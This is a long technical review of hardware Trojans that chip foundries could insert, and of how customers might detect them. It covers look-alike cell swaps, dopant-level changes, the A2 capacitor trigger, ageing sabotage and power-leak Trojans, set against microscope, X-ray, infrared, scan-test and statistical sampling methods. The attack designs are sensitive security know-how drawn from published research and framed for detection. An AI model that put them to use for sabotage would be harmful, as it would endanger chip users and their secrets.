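An attacker can do damage by inverting a signal. Dorschel and colleagues showed this with Ibex, an open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. They produced complete layouts of the core for the 65 and 28 nm processes, then replaced three cells in one layout and two in the other with their look-alikes. In the altered designs, the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a protected operation always allows it. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks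 on the device's firmware.

Nobody manufactured these chips, so the conclusion that a microscope would miss the swaps comes from existing pictures of the same cell types on the four original chips. The pictures are a reasonable basis because they show real silicon from the same libraries.

The example is less threatening if the customer also runs electrical tests. Dorschel and colleagues assume that such tests would be unlikely to detect the change, but they didn't try any. Their change is always active, so a program that attempts a forbidden operation would succeed and expose it. An ordinary scan test would probably expose it too, because each altered signal would have the opposite of the value expected from the customer's netlist. The customer would have to run the test, since a dishonest foundry could falsify the results.

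To pass electrical tests, the attacker would have to add a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues say would take many more replaced cells. Building a trigger entirely from look-alikes that happen to be in the right places would be hard, and any other added or replaced cell could show up under the microscope. Each kind of check can therefore catch some attacks that the other would miss, although nobody seems to have tested them together against an attacker who expects both.

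### Designing without the look-alikes

A customer who finds the matching pairs before finishing the layout can tell the design software not to use them. The software has to avoid both cells in a pair. If the design still contained the inverter, for example, an attacker could replace it with the buffer. The attacker could still use the excluded cells, which remain in the foundry's library, but they would look different from the cells they replaced.

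Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28 nm version of the processor core. The five pairs involve nine types of cell, because one buffer matches two different inverters. Each type comes in eight variants, so the researchers excluded 72 cells. The new design needed 0.013% more area and 0.022% more power, and its timing was 0.047% worse.

These overheads are negligible, but they come from one small core with a target speed of 50 megahertz, which is slow for a 28 nm chip. A design that has to run as fast as possible might be affected more by losing some of its buffers and inverters. Even with the five pairs excluded, some of the remaining pairs differ by one via, so the customer still needs good pictures.

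The analysis is needed only once per library. With the 28 nm images, it took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review. A customer who has the full drawings of the cells could take the via positions from those instead of using a microscope. Dorschel and colleagues also ask the suppliers of cell libraries to ensure that no two types of cell share a via pattern. None of this helps someone who buys a finished processor and had no say in its design.

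### How many chips have to be destroyed?

Even a perfect inspection with a scanning electron microscope clears only the chip that the laboratory took apart, so the customer has to inspect a random sample and infer whether the other chips match the layout. Infrared and X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact.

If a fraction p of the chips in a large batch contain Trojans, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad chip, this must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

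| Share of chips with a Trojan | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are correct only if the inspection never misses a Trojan. If it missed half of them, the customer would need 598 chips instead of 299. If the Trojan consisted only of look-alike cells, no sample would be large enough.

A smaller batch requires slightly fewer inspections, but they destroy a larger share of the batch. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 contain a Trojan, the customer has to destroy about 258 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

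At 36 hours per chip, one microscope would take about 15 months to image 299 copies of the 28 nm chip and 12 years to image 2,995. Even if a customer imaged 299 chips from a batch of 100,000 and found nothing wrong, several hundred of the others could still contain Trojans.

An attacker can more easily tamper with only a few chips if the chips are small. The equipment that projects masks onto silicon usually exposes an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so one mask can hold about 200 copies of a 2 by 2 millimetre chip. An attacker who changes one copy puts the Trojan in about 0.5% of the chips without paying for extra masks. A mask for an 800 mm² chip, about the size of the largest processors, has room for only one copy. Any change to that mask affects every chip made with it, and inspecting one of them could reveal the change. To tamper with only some of these larger chips, the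 foundry would have to make a second set of masks, or somebody would have to swap chips after manufacture.

The customer also has to choose which chips to inspect, and do so after delivery. A foundry that chooses them can hand over clean ones, and a sample taken as chips leave the factory can't reveal a later swap.

### How long would a large processor take?

The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 mm², or about 37 hours per square millimetre. At this rate, an 800 mm² chip would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years on one microscope. The rates for the other three chips would give 10,000 to 40,000 hours. These figures are extrapolations, and nobody has carried out such an inspection.

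The time needed to image a chip depends on how much area each picture covers and how long the beam stays on each point. For a chip of 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres, Vashistha and colleagues list times from 6 seconds to 265 hours. The fastest settings produce pictures too blurred for finding changes.

Newer chips need sharper pictures, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. At 1 nm per pixel, one square millimetre contains 10^12 pixels. If the beam spent two millionths of a second on each, imaging an 800 mm² chip would take about 50 years.

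Microscopes with many beams would image a whole chip much faster. ZEISS sells one with 91 beams that it claims can image a square millimetre with 4 nm pixels in less than two minutes. At that speed, an 800 mm² chip would take about 27 hours. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes a larger version that imaged part of a graphics processor, recording 1.7 billion 5 nm pixels in 0.6 seconds. At that speed, 800 mm² would take a little over three hours, not counting the time needed to move the chip between images. Both speeds come from the manufacturer, and neither comes from a full search for Trojans.

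A customer with only ordinary microscopes could use 30 of them to photograph the whole design in about 1,000 hours, with each microscope covering a different thirtieth of the design on a different chip. This finds a Trojan that is in every chip, but could easily miss one that is in only a few.

Faster imaging does not reduce the number of false alarms. At Puschner and colleagues' false-alarm rate, an 800 mm² chip with similar cells would produce about 285,000 false alarms for replaced cells. Dorschel and colleagues' method would reduce this to about 76,000, which would still take a person more than 1,200 hours to check at one minute each. Cleaner samples and better software would help more with this problem than a faster microscope.

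Machine learning is one option, but published tests are small. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a model to turn noisy microscope pictures into clean drawings of the cells, and report that it detected changes to the layout with over 91% accuracy. Their pictures covered a square 0.156 mm on each side, about 0.2% of the chip, and they trained the model on 80% of this set and tested it on the other 20%. If the errors included many false alarms, 91% accuracy would also be far too low for searching millions of cells.

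Preparing the sample gets harder too, because the whole chip has to be thinned evenly. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) show in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* that this is possible for 10 nm chips. They thin the silicon mechanically to less than five thousandths of a millimetre and remove the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors. The gas also etches away the transistors themselves, leaving the pattern of insulation around them. An inspector can still compare this pattern and the vias with the layout, but no public study seems to have done so cell by cell for a whole chip more advanced than 28 nm. Foundries introduced 28 nm processes around 2011, and the processors in today's data centres are several generations newer.

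## Can the very chip that will be used be inspected without destroying it?

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the customer destroys some chips to inspect them and infers that the rest are clean. An inspection that leaves the chip intact avoids this inference, but someone could still swap the chip afterwards, a problem security engineers call "time of check versus time of use". In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), bunnie Huang gives the example of a chip mailed to an X-ray facility and back. Unless the owner carries the chip in person, a dishonest courier can replace it on the return journey. The safest arrangement is for users to inspect the chip themselves, inside the finished device.

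### X-ray ptychography

X-ray ptychography is the most detailed way to look inside an intact chip. A chip's small structures absorb few X-rays, so an ordinary X-ray image shows them with little contrast. But metal and insulation delay the X-rays by different amounts, and ptychography measures these delays.

It needs a coherent beam, one whose waves are in step like those of a laser. The beam illuminates a spot about two micrometres wide (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). Waves scattered by the wires in that spot interfere and form a pattern on a detector several metres away. The delays show up in the phase of the waves, meaning how far each one is through its cycle, but the detector records only the pattern's brightness.

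To recover the phase, the instrument moves the chip slightly between exposures so that the spots overlap. Each point then contributes to several patterns, and software searches for the one picture that fits all of them. This gives a view from one direction. The instrument then rotates the chip, repeating the process at many angles, and the software combines the views into a three-dimensional image, as in a medical CT scan.

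In 2017 a group used X-rays from the Swiss Light Source to image part of an Intel processor made in a 22 nm process. Their paper, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, reports a resolution of 14.6 nm in all directions. Two of the researchers, Levi and Aeppli, explain in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that the group first cut a cylinder 10 µm wide out of the chip because the X-rays penetrated only about 30 µm. The X-rays left the cylinder intact, but cutting it out had already ruined the processor.

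A whole chip is about 10 mm wide, much too far for the beam to pass through from edge to edge. The group therefore developed a version called laminography, which tilts the chip so that the beam crosses it at a slant, and published results for 16 nm chips in 2019. To test it, they altered one wiring layer in the design file and compared the file with the scan. The difference was obvious, but they knew where to look, so the test was easier than the blind search by Puschner and colleagues.

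Laminography doesn't require cutting out a piece, but it may still leave the chip unusable. The penetration depth is 30 µm, and the silicon under a chip's circuits is usually several hundred micrometres thick, so somebody would have to grind most of it away first. Too much X-ray exposure can also deform the chip. Levi and Aeppli don't say whether any chip still worked after a scan.

The method is also slow. In the first experiments, a square 0.3 mm on each side took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, and an area 40 µm wide took 60 hours at 19 nm. If the smaller area was square and its wiring about 5 µm deep, the second scan covered roughly 130 cubic micrometres per hour. bunnie gives a much lower rate, about 20 cubic micrometres in three hours. Even at the higher rate, scanning a chip of one square centimetre would take more than 400 years.

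Resolution has improved faster than the area covered. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nm with 40 hours of data, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). They replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let the software correct for a wobble in the beam. But the depth of chip in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 14.6 to 4 nm makes it about 13 times smaller. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes software that extends this depth at least tenfold, but says that such methods are still too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale.

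A brighter X-ray source would speed up scanning. The Swiss Light Source reopened in August 2025 after an upgrade (*A bright light for Switzerland*, 2025), and Physics Today reported that the upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics there but doesn't yet report a faster scan. Levi and Aeppli expected better sources and optics to eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If scans sped up by the same factor, the 400-year scan would take about 16 days.

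The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a building-sized ring in which magnets bend a beam of very fast electrons so that it emits X-rays. There are few such machines, so the chip usually has to be shipped to one. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used a smaller instrument, producing X-rays by aiming an electron microscope's beam at a platinum coating on the back of a chip. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, and estimate that two hours would have been enough. But the method needs a heavily prepared sample, and they had to thin the chip until only six layers of circuitry and 8.6 µm of silicon remained.

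Turning the measurements into an image is also difficult. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026) scanned part of a commercial microchip at a German synchrotron. A conventional three-dimensional grid for this region would have had more than 32 billion unknown values. Small errors in the recorded positions made the usual two-step reconstruction unusable, but a new method that fits all the measurements together recovered the structure.

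### Seeing through silicon with infrared light

bunnie's method, IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ), shows far less detail but works on a chip that is already soldered into a device. The user shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the metal closest to the transistors.

Silicon absorbs light well only if each photon has enough energy to free an electron, about 1.1 electronvolts. Photons have less energy at longer wavelengths and fall below this threshold at about 1,100 nm. Silicon therefore changes from nearly opaque to nearly transparent between 1,000 and 1,100 nm.

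The camera's sensor is also made of silicon and detects light by absorbing it, so it barely detects wavelengths that pass easily through the chip. A wavelength of about 1,050 nm is a workable compromise. Huang estimates that at 1,000 nm a 0.3 mm layer of silicon lets through about 10% of the light and the sensor has about 10% of its peak sensitivity, which makes the picture roughly 100 times fainter than one in visible light. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for this. The user also has to remove the camera's infrared-blocking filter.

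The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Two common types do. Wafer-level chip-scale packages are little more than bare silicon with solder balls, and flip-chip packages hold the chip face down. In the talk *IRIS*, bunnie adds that the back should have no paint or film and should ideally be polished. Chips in plastic cases are unsuitable, as are those on heavily doped silicon, which contains many added impurity atoms and scatters too much light. Some of the newest processors get their power through metal on the back, which blocks the view. bunnie suggests keeping a device's secret keys in a separate, older type of chip that users can inspect.

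A basic set-up costs less than 300 euros, and an automated one costs about 5,000 and photographs a whole chip in minutes. The wavelength of the light prevents both from resolving details much smaller than one micrometre. On a 130 nm chip, this is enough to see individual standard cells as fuzzy blobs, and bunnie thinks it gives a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On a 22 nm chip, a gate can be only a few pixels across, and he estimates that the image can rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden extra registers. The back of that chip was unpolished, so a better finish should lower that number.

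IRIS can't show the upper wiring because the lowest metal layer reflects the light. Looking from the front wouldn't help, since the solder balls and circuit board are in the way and the top metal layer is often a regular grid that distributes power.

bunnie sorts possible changes by how hard they are to detect. A network chip altered to record traffic might need a small processor and several kilobytes of memory, which would be easy to spot in an infrared picture. A change of 10 to 100 gates is "probably detectable" because it would usually disturb the arrangement of the cells around it. However, an attacker who controlled the layout closely might preserve the overall pattern. A change confined to the middle wiring layers would leave the picture exactly the same.

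These judgements also require a reference. bunnie assumes that both altered and unaltered chips are in circulation, so users can spot differences by comparing their pictures. If the foundry altered every chip, the pictures would all match, and users would need the design files to find the change.

### Combining the image with a scan test

An electrical scan test can check the wiring that the image doesn't show, but an altered chip might return false results. bunnie proposes using each check to cover the other's weakness.

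Suppose the foundry rewires the lock so that it ignores the second half of the code. This needs no extra gates, so the picture looks normal. But a scan test that loaded two codes differing only in the second half would expose the change, because the lock would report a match. To pass, the altered chip would have to give the correct answer during the test and the wrong one afterwards.

With an ordinary scan test, the chip could do this by keeping its original comparator and adding just a gate or two that use the test signal to determine whether the second half counts. A careful count might reveal those gates at 130 nm, but at 22 nm they would easily fall within the image's margin of error.

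The test therefore has to make cheating require more circuitry. Huang suggests a self-test that mixes data from the chip's normal operation with test data and produces a checksum, a short value that depends on all of it. A cheating chip would have to keep track of what the data should have been, which he assumes would take an extra register and a few gates for each bit. For example, if a test forced the chip to track 100 additional bits, it would need about 100 extra registers, roughly four times as many as a 22 nm image might miss. Inspectors would then either see the registers in the image or get wrong answers from the test.

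bunnie also proposes splitting the scan chain into several segments and sending each one data that can't be predicted from the others. Running the test at high speed would force any hidden gates to be close to the circuit they imitate, since distant ones would respond too late. This would reduce the area in which an inspector has to look for them.

In 2023 Huang estimated that a 28 nm chip would need only a few bits of data in the checksum. Huang's later figure of a couple of dozen hidden registers at 22 nm suggests that estimate was too optimistic, at least for chips with an unpolished back.

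So far, bunnie's machine has photographed whole chips, and at 130 nm he has matched the picture to the cells in the design files. As of his December 2024 talk, he was still trying to train software to count gates automatically. No one seems to have published a trial of the combined method on a deliberately altered chip.

The method also lacks a proof that cheating requires as many gates as bunnie expects. He hopes to prove this with formal methods, and until then calls the method probabilistic. Such proofs are difficult because they have to cover every possible circuit, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, an attacker might store the necessary data in existing memory that the chip doesn't use during the test.

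Even with such a proof, a Trojan with a 64-bit trigger would almost certainly stay dormant throughout the test, so only the image could reveal it. A register takes up roughly as much space as five simple gates, so the trigger's 63 gates would fit in the space of about 13 registers, which is within bunnie's margin of error at 22 nm. Combining the test and the image should therefore work much better at 130 nm, where the image might show each gate.

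### The Baochip-1x

The Baochip-1x, released in 2026, is a security chip designed for this kind of inspection. Its package leaves the back exposed. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it in a 22 nm process, and an evaluation board with the chip costs $9.50. The maker, Baochip, describes the RTL as "mostly open".

Anyone can read the RTL of the chip's main processor and of the four small processors that handle input and output. The closed parts include the bus that carries data around the chip, the physical USB interface, and analog circuits such as the voltage regulators. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) and related posts, bunnie argues that these closed parts are effectively wires, because data should come out the same as it went in. Users can test this, but he acknowledges that such tests can't rule out a backdoor. The bus would also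 be a useful place for a backdoor, since secrets pass through it.

The Baochip-1x has another closed part that bunnie's argument doesn't cover, a proprietary ARM processor. To avoid paying for his own masks, bunnie added his processors to unused space on a chip designed mainly by the company Crossbar, whose version uses the ARM processor. The maker permanently disables that processor in the Baochip-1x when testing the chips. Users have to trust that this worked, and an infrared picture probably can't confirm it.

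The best-developed use of infrared inspection on this chip is the search for hidden memory. A few kilobytes of extra memory wouldn't noticeably change the chip's size or power consumption, and software might not find it because it could stay switched off until it received a secret sequence of values. But memory comes in large rectangular blocks with their own supporting circuits, and bunnie says even a basic home set-up could show an extra block. Users can count the blocks in the picture and compare the total with the number in the RTL.

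An attacker might instead enlarge an existing block. One of the chip's blocks holds 1,024 words of 32 bits, arranged in 256 rows of four words. The individual memory cells are too small to see, but each of the 32 bits in a word has a visible circuit at the edge of the block, so making the words longer would add circuits there.

Extra rows are harder to detect. The block's 1,024 words use every combination of a 10-bit address, so one more row would require an eleventh bit and a larger address circuit. If the attacker has to use the foundry's standard memory designs, bunnie expects the larger circuit to be visible. He is less certain if the attacker works at the foundry and can redraw the block by hand. In that case, he thinks an image would probably reveal the row at 22 nm, but he can't rule out a change small enough to miss.

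According to bunnie, inspection reduces the memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. This makes it much harder to hide a program, but a single extra row in this block would hold 16 bytes, enough for a copy of a 128-bit key. He replies that the attacker would also have to hide the logic that copies and uses the key, which would hardly be worth the effort. His argument is plausible for most users, but less reassuring for someone whose key is valuable enough to justify that effort.

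The evidence comes from reading pictures of a chip whose design bunnie already knew, and nobody had hidden memory in it for him to find. An outside laboratory took the detailed pictures with an expensive laser microscope. A home set-up shows many of the same features less clearly.

### Precursor and the FPGA argument

bunnie's earlier device, Precursor, takes a different approach. It runs its processor on an FPGA, so the factory that makes the silicon doesn't know where the processor will be. Design software later decides which of the FPGA's general-purpose blocks will hold the processor and its secrets. Owners can build the design themselves and change the arrangement.

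Storing a secret at a random location on an FPGA makes it hard to aim a Trojan at that secret. Suppose an FPGA has 65,000 registers and the attacker connects a Trojan to one of them in advance. If the owner's software later places a 128-bit key at random, the chance that this register holds any part of the key is about 1 in 500.

The protection doesn't cover the parts of an FPGA that are the same for every customer, such as its pins, its memory blocks and the circuit that loads the design. The undocumented access in the ProASIC3 was in this kind of fixed circuitry. The loading circuit receives the entire design, so a complex enough Trojan there could try to recognise a well-known processor and work out where its key is stored.

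The argument is also weaker if many owners install the same ready-made configuration file, because an attacker could study the file and target later batches of the FPGA. Owners who create their own arrangement have to trust the software that produces it, and they still have no direct evidence that their FPGA is clean.

FPGAs are also expensive, so bunnie wanted to replace Precursor's FPGA with a cheaper dedicated chip. The foundry that makes a dedicated chip knows exactly where the processor is, so the user has more reason to inspect the silicon.

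## Which physical changes escape both tests and inspection?

A foundry can change how a chip behaves without adding a gate or moving a wire. The layout specifies the outline of every region on every layer, but not how thick the insulation is, how the silicon's chemical make-up varies with depth, or how quickly the transistors wear out. These depend on the foundry's manufacturing recipe, which customers rarely see in full.

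A netlist leaves out even more. It describes an inverter only by the rule that its output is the opposite of its input. A real inverter also has a delay, a power consumption, a minimum supply voltage and a limited life. An attacker can change any of these without breaking the rule, at least while the chip is new and runs under normal conditions.

### Changing the chemistry of a transistor

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants. N-type dopants supply extra electrons, and p-type dopants create gaps for missing electrons. Current flows easily in only one direction across a junction between n-type and p-type silicon. Each transistor has small regions of one type inside a larger region of the other, called a well, and the junctions keep these regions electrically separate.

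If the foundry puts the wrong dopant in one of the small regions, its junction disappears and the region connects to the well, which is normally wired to the power supply or to ground. This can fix a gate's output at 1 or 0. The chip no longer matches the layout, which specifies the dopant for each region, but every wire, via and outline is still as drawn. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed Trojans made this way in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), the extended version of a 2013 conference paper. They point out that a very similar technique already hides the circuits of some commercial chips from competitors, so it is clearly feasible.

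Their main example is a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Devices use such generators to create secret keys. The final stage stores two 128-bit values, K and c, and encrypts c with K to produce each random number. In a clean generator both values are unpredictable, so an attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing the result. In the altered one, dopants fix all of K and all but n bits of c. Becker and colleagues tested n = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible results. Someone who knows the fixed bits could try them all on an ordinary computer. The numbers look random to everybody else because encryption scrambles its input. They passed the standard randomness tests from NIST, a US government agency.

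The generator also tests itself each time it powers up. It processes a known series of bits and reduces four of its outputs to a 32-bit checksum. Wrong outputs have a 1 in 2^32 chance of producing the right checksum, and an attacker who can simulate the circuit has time to look for fixed values that produce it. A 128-bit checksum would make that search impractical.

This Trojan escapes electrical testing largely because Intel left scan chains out of the generator for security reasons. A scan test should otherwise catch it, because with n = 32 it consists of 224 registers stuck at one value. Scan tests would usually cover a dopant change elsewhere on a chip, and such a change can't easily evade them because it has to work with the existing transistors, which leaves little room for a trigger.

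Becker and colleagues simulated their Trojans but did not manufacture them. They expected microscopes to miss the changes because ordinary images show wires and outlines but not dopants.

That expectation was too pessimistic. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an SEM can distinguish dopants by how they affect electric charge. At suitable settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the chip than it delivers, leaving the surface positively charged. Electrons from the silicon below flow in to replace the missing ones. A metal contact on a large conducting region receives plenty of electrons and looks bright. A contact on a small, isolated region stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, and looks dark. The dopants determine the size of the region because current can't flow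 freely across the junctions.

The test chip, made in a 180 nm process, contained 100 cells whose function depended only on their dopants. After polishing away the wiring, Sugawara and colleagues could hardly see any difference with an optical microscope. With the SEM, they could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and well at a magnification of 6,000, but only one stood out at 1,500. Four times the magnification requires 16 times as many pictures, so an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates would need about 1,200 pictures at 6,000, compared with 77 at 1,500.

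This is good evidence that the wrong dopant is visible, but the researchers knew what each cell contained, so it doesn't show how many changes a blind search would miss. They also tested only regions doped entirely one way or the other. Becker and colleagues had also proposed that a foundry could dope only part of a region to make the transistor weaker. Nobody seems to have tested whether a microscope would show that change.

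Evidence from newer chips is indirect, because it comes from studies that did not look for Trojans. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) used the same charging effect to read data from a 40 nm memory, but with a beam of ions instead of electrons. The blog Image Sensors World (2025) describes a preprint in which researchers mapped the composition of part of an image sensor, resolving details smaller than 20 nm, by knocking atoms off the sample and measuring their masses.

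### Triggers that collect charge

A conventional trigger that counts events needs dozens of gates. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a circuit that replaces them with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The circuit moves a little charge into the capacitor each time a chosen wire changes value, and the charge constantly leaks away. If the wire changes rapidly for long enough, the capacitor fills and activates the payload, which gives an ordinary program full control of the processor. The chosen wire rarely changes in normal use, but an attacker's program can switch it back and forth.

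Yang and colleagues added this Trojan to the OR1200 processor and had the chip made in a 65 nm process. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 µm, about 0.0006% of the chip's 2.1 mm². A digital version would have needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. The Trojan worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. On average, the capacitor filled after the wire switched 7 to 14 times, depending on the trigger version and the switching speed. Running five ordinary programs never set off the Trojan.

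The Trojan's effects on power and delay are also far too small for fingerprinting to detect reliably. The processor used between 16 and 24 milliwatts while running the programs, and readings for the same program varied by about 3 microwatts. In simulation, the trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts. It slowed the wire it was attached to by about a picosecond, compared with a clock period of 4,000 picoseconds.

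A scan test might trigger the Trojan by accident, because shifting data through the registers makes many wires change rapidly. Yang and colleagues don't report trying a scan test, and a gate tied to the test signal would prevent the accidental triggering.

"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" argues that a scanning electron microscope would miss the A2 trigger because the trigger looks almost the same as other cells. This is probably too pessimistic if the customer has the layout. The trigger has to fit into a gap where the layout shows only filler cells, and Puschner and colleagues found every cell added to such gaps. Nobody seems to have searched a chip containing A2 in this way.

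Yang and colleagues recommend a circuit that monitors the chip while it runs. Hou, He and colleagues (2018) built one called R2D2, described in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*. R2D2 counts how often selected wires change and interrupts the processor if the count gets too high. They manufactured a 130 nm processor with this detector and a Trojan based on A2. The Trojan worked, and the detector raised an alarm when a program made the guarded wire change rapidly. The detector used about 80 gates. The chip's total power was 123.1 milliwatts whether the Trojan was triggered or disabled, which confirms that measuring total power can miss even an active Trojan of this kind.

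R2D2 depends heavily on its settings. It counts changes in successive windows of 256 clock ticks and raises an alarm at 64. An attacker's changes might be split evenly between two windows, so reliably catching a trigger that needs N changes requires an alarm at N/2 or fewer. The Trojan on the 130 nm chip needed about 180 changes in simulation. Yang and colleagues' triggers needed as few as seven, so they would have fired long before the count reached 64, and catching them reliably would require an alarm at three. That limit could cause frequent false alarms. Hou and colleagues consider these tolerable because the processor only has to pause while software checks whether anything important has changed.

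The detector also protects only the wires its designers choose, and a foundry that recognised it could disable it. *SPICED* (2024) mentions a successor to A2, called DELTA, that an attacker can connect to any wire, including a busy one, so counting unusual activity on quiet wires wouldn't catch it. *SPICED* uses a language model to search netlists for analog Trojans before manufacture, so it can't detect anything the foundry adds later.

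Other detectors don't depend on a particular wire. In *TPAD*, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) combine checks during testing with checks while the chip runs, and they tried these on manufactured chips that could imitate Trojans. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) puts electromagnetic sensors on the chip itself, where each measures a small area. Such sensors may detect a Trojan only once it activates. The experiments in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, for example, distinguished clean encryption circuits from ones with activated Trojans.

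Analog triggers can also respond to physical signals from outside the chip. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such triggers into the circuits of 14 sensors and activated them with an average success rate above 95%. A test of the sensor's digital side would never produce the physical signals that activate them.

### Chips that wear out early or run too close to the limit

All transistors slow down with age. A steady voltage gradually makes them harder to switch on, and fast-moving electrons get stuck in their insulation. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which a foundry alters its recipe to speed up both effects. The change affects the whole chip, and the paper that proposed it did not include a manufactured example. Becker and colleagues add that the attacker can't predict when a given chip will fail, so the method is suitable for sabotage but not for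 stealing a key.

A factory test of a new chip can't reveal this change, because nothing is wrong yet. Inspection would probably miss it too, because all the shapes are correct. Yang and colleagues think a customer would have to destroy many chips and measure their materials to work out what the foundry had done.

A better option is to age some chips deliberately. Manufacturers routinely do this by running a sample at 125 °C for 1,000 hours. Under a common assumption about how heat speeds up wear (an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts), an hour at 125 °C equals about 78 hours at 55 °C, so the test represents almost nine years of use. A chip altered to fail after two years should fail after about 225 hours. If all 231 chips in a typical sample survive, the customer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.3% of the batch would fail the same test.

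This reasoning has gaps. Different kinds of wear respond differently to heat, and trapped electrons can be a bigger problem in the cold, at least in older processes. The customer has to choose the sample and run the test, as with inspection. No public experiment seems to have tried the test on chips with an ageing Trojan. If such chips reached a data centre, their failures might well look like the ordinary ageing that Zheng and colleagues reported in ByteDance's graphics processors.

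A foundry can also make a chip unreliable from the start by using up its timing margin. Suppose a signal has 4 nanoseconds to get from one register to the next and normally takes 3.5. If the foundry weakens some transistors along that path, the signal might take 3.9. The chip still works at its rated speed of 250 megahertz, but a 3% slowdown from heat or a low supply voltage would make it fail. Equivalence checking ignores delay, and the software that checks timing before manufacture uses delay figures for normal transistors.

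A tester can find the change by raising the clock speed until the chip makes an error. In this example, a clean chip would fail at about 286 megahertz and the altered one at about 256. Lowering the voltage has a similar effect. It could also expose a Trojan that Yang and colleagues describe, in which altered dopants take effect only when the supply voltage dips.

A tester can detect a slowed path only by using inputs that send a signal along it. In 2016 Samaneh Ghandali and colleagues simulated a multiplier that gave wrong answers only for rare inputs, because only those inputs used the slowed path. Raising the clock speed or measuring delays directly would help only if the test included one of those inputs.

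### Correct outputs that leak a secret

The power a circuit uses depends slightly on the data it processes. Someone who measures how much power an encryption chip uses many times can sometimes work out the key, so secure chips include circuits that hide this dependence. A Trojan can undo this protection without changing any output.

Becker and colleagues simulated a dopant change in a small part of a protected encryption circuit. The circuit calculates each bit together with its opposite, so the number of 1s stays the same, and randomly swaps the two to hide any remaining difference in power use. They altered the dopants in two gates so that, for one combination of inputs, current flows straight from the power supply to ground. The gates still give the right outputs but use about twice as much power.

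An attacker who knew which gates were altered could easily identify the key, since the power predicted for the correct key had a correlation of up to 0.997 with the simulated power. An evaluator who didn't know which gates were altered would be unlikely to notice the changes, because the altered circuit resisted three common attacks as well as the original did. But the simulation contained no noise and covered only a fraction of a chip, and the original circuit already had a small leak.

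Perez and Pagliarini made a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits, each with a Trojan that leaks the key through power consumption (*Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, 2021). The Trojans worked on every sample they tested. The researchers estimate that a person with access to the finished layout could add one in a little over an hour. The Trojans require extra gates, so a scanning electron microscope should reveal them.

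*Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) describes a Trojan that adjusts the delays in a protected encryption circuit so that the protection fails, and the circuit leaks, only at a certain clock frequency. The researchers made versions in 90 and 65 nm processes, and both resisted attacks except at the triggering frequency. They concede that their small, fast circuit was not an ideal place to hide such a Trojan.

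Equivalence checks and output tests can't find any of these leaks. A customer can instead measure whether the chip's power depends on its data at all, without guessing where the leak is. In a common version of this test, the chip encrypts one fixed message many times and random messages many times, and the tester compares the average power of the two groups. If the averages differ by d, the random variation has a standard deviation of σ, and each group has n measurements, the test statistic is

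t = d / (σ√(2/n)).

Evaluators usually treat a t-value above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. If the difference between the two groups' averages is one hundredth as large as the random variation, reaching that threshold takes about 405,000 measurements per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements needed.

This test should detect a constant leak like the one Becker and colleagues simulated, although they did not try it. Their original circuit might also fail the test, and the customer would then have to show that the altered circuit leaks more. If a leak depends on clock frequency, the tester would have to repeat the measurements at many frequencies and voltages.

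### Smaller cells, power from behind and stacks of chips

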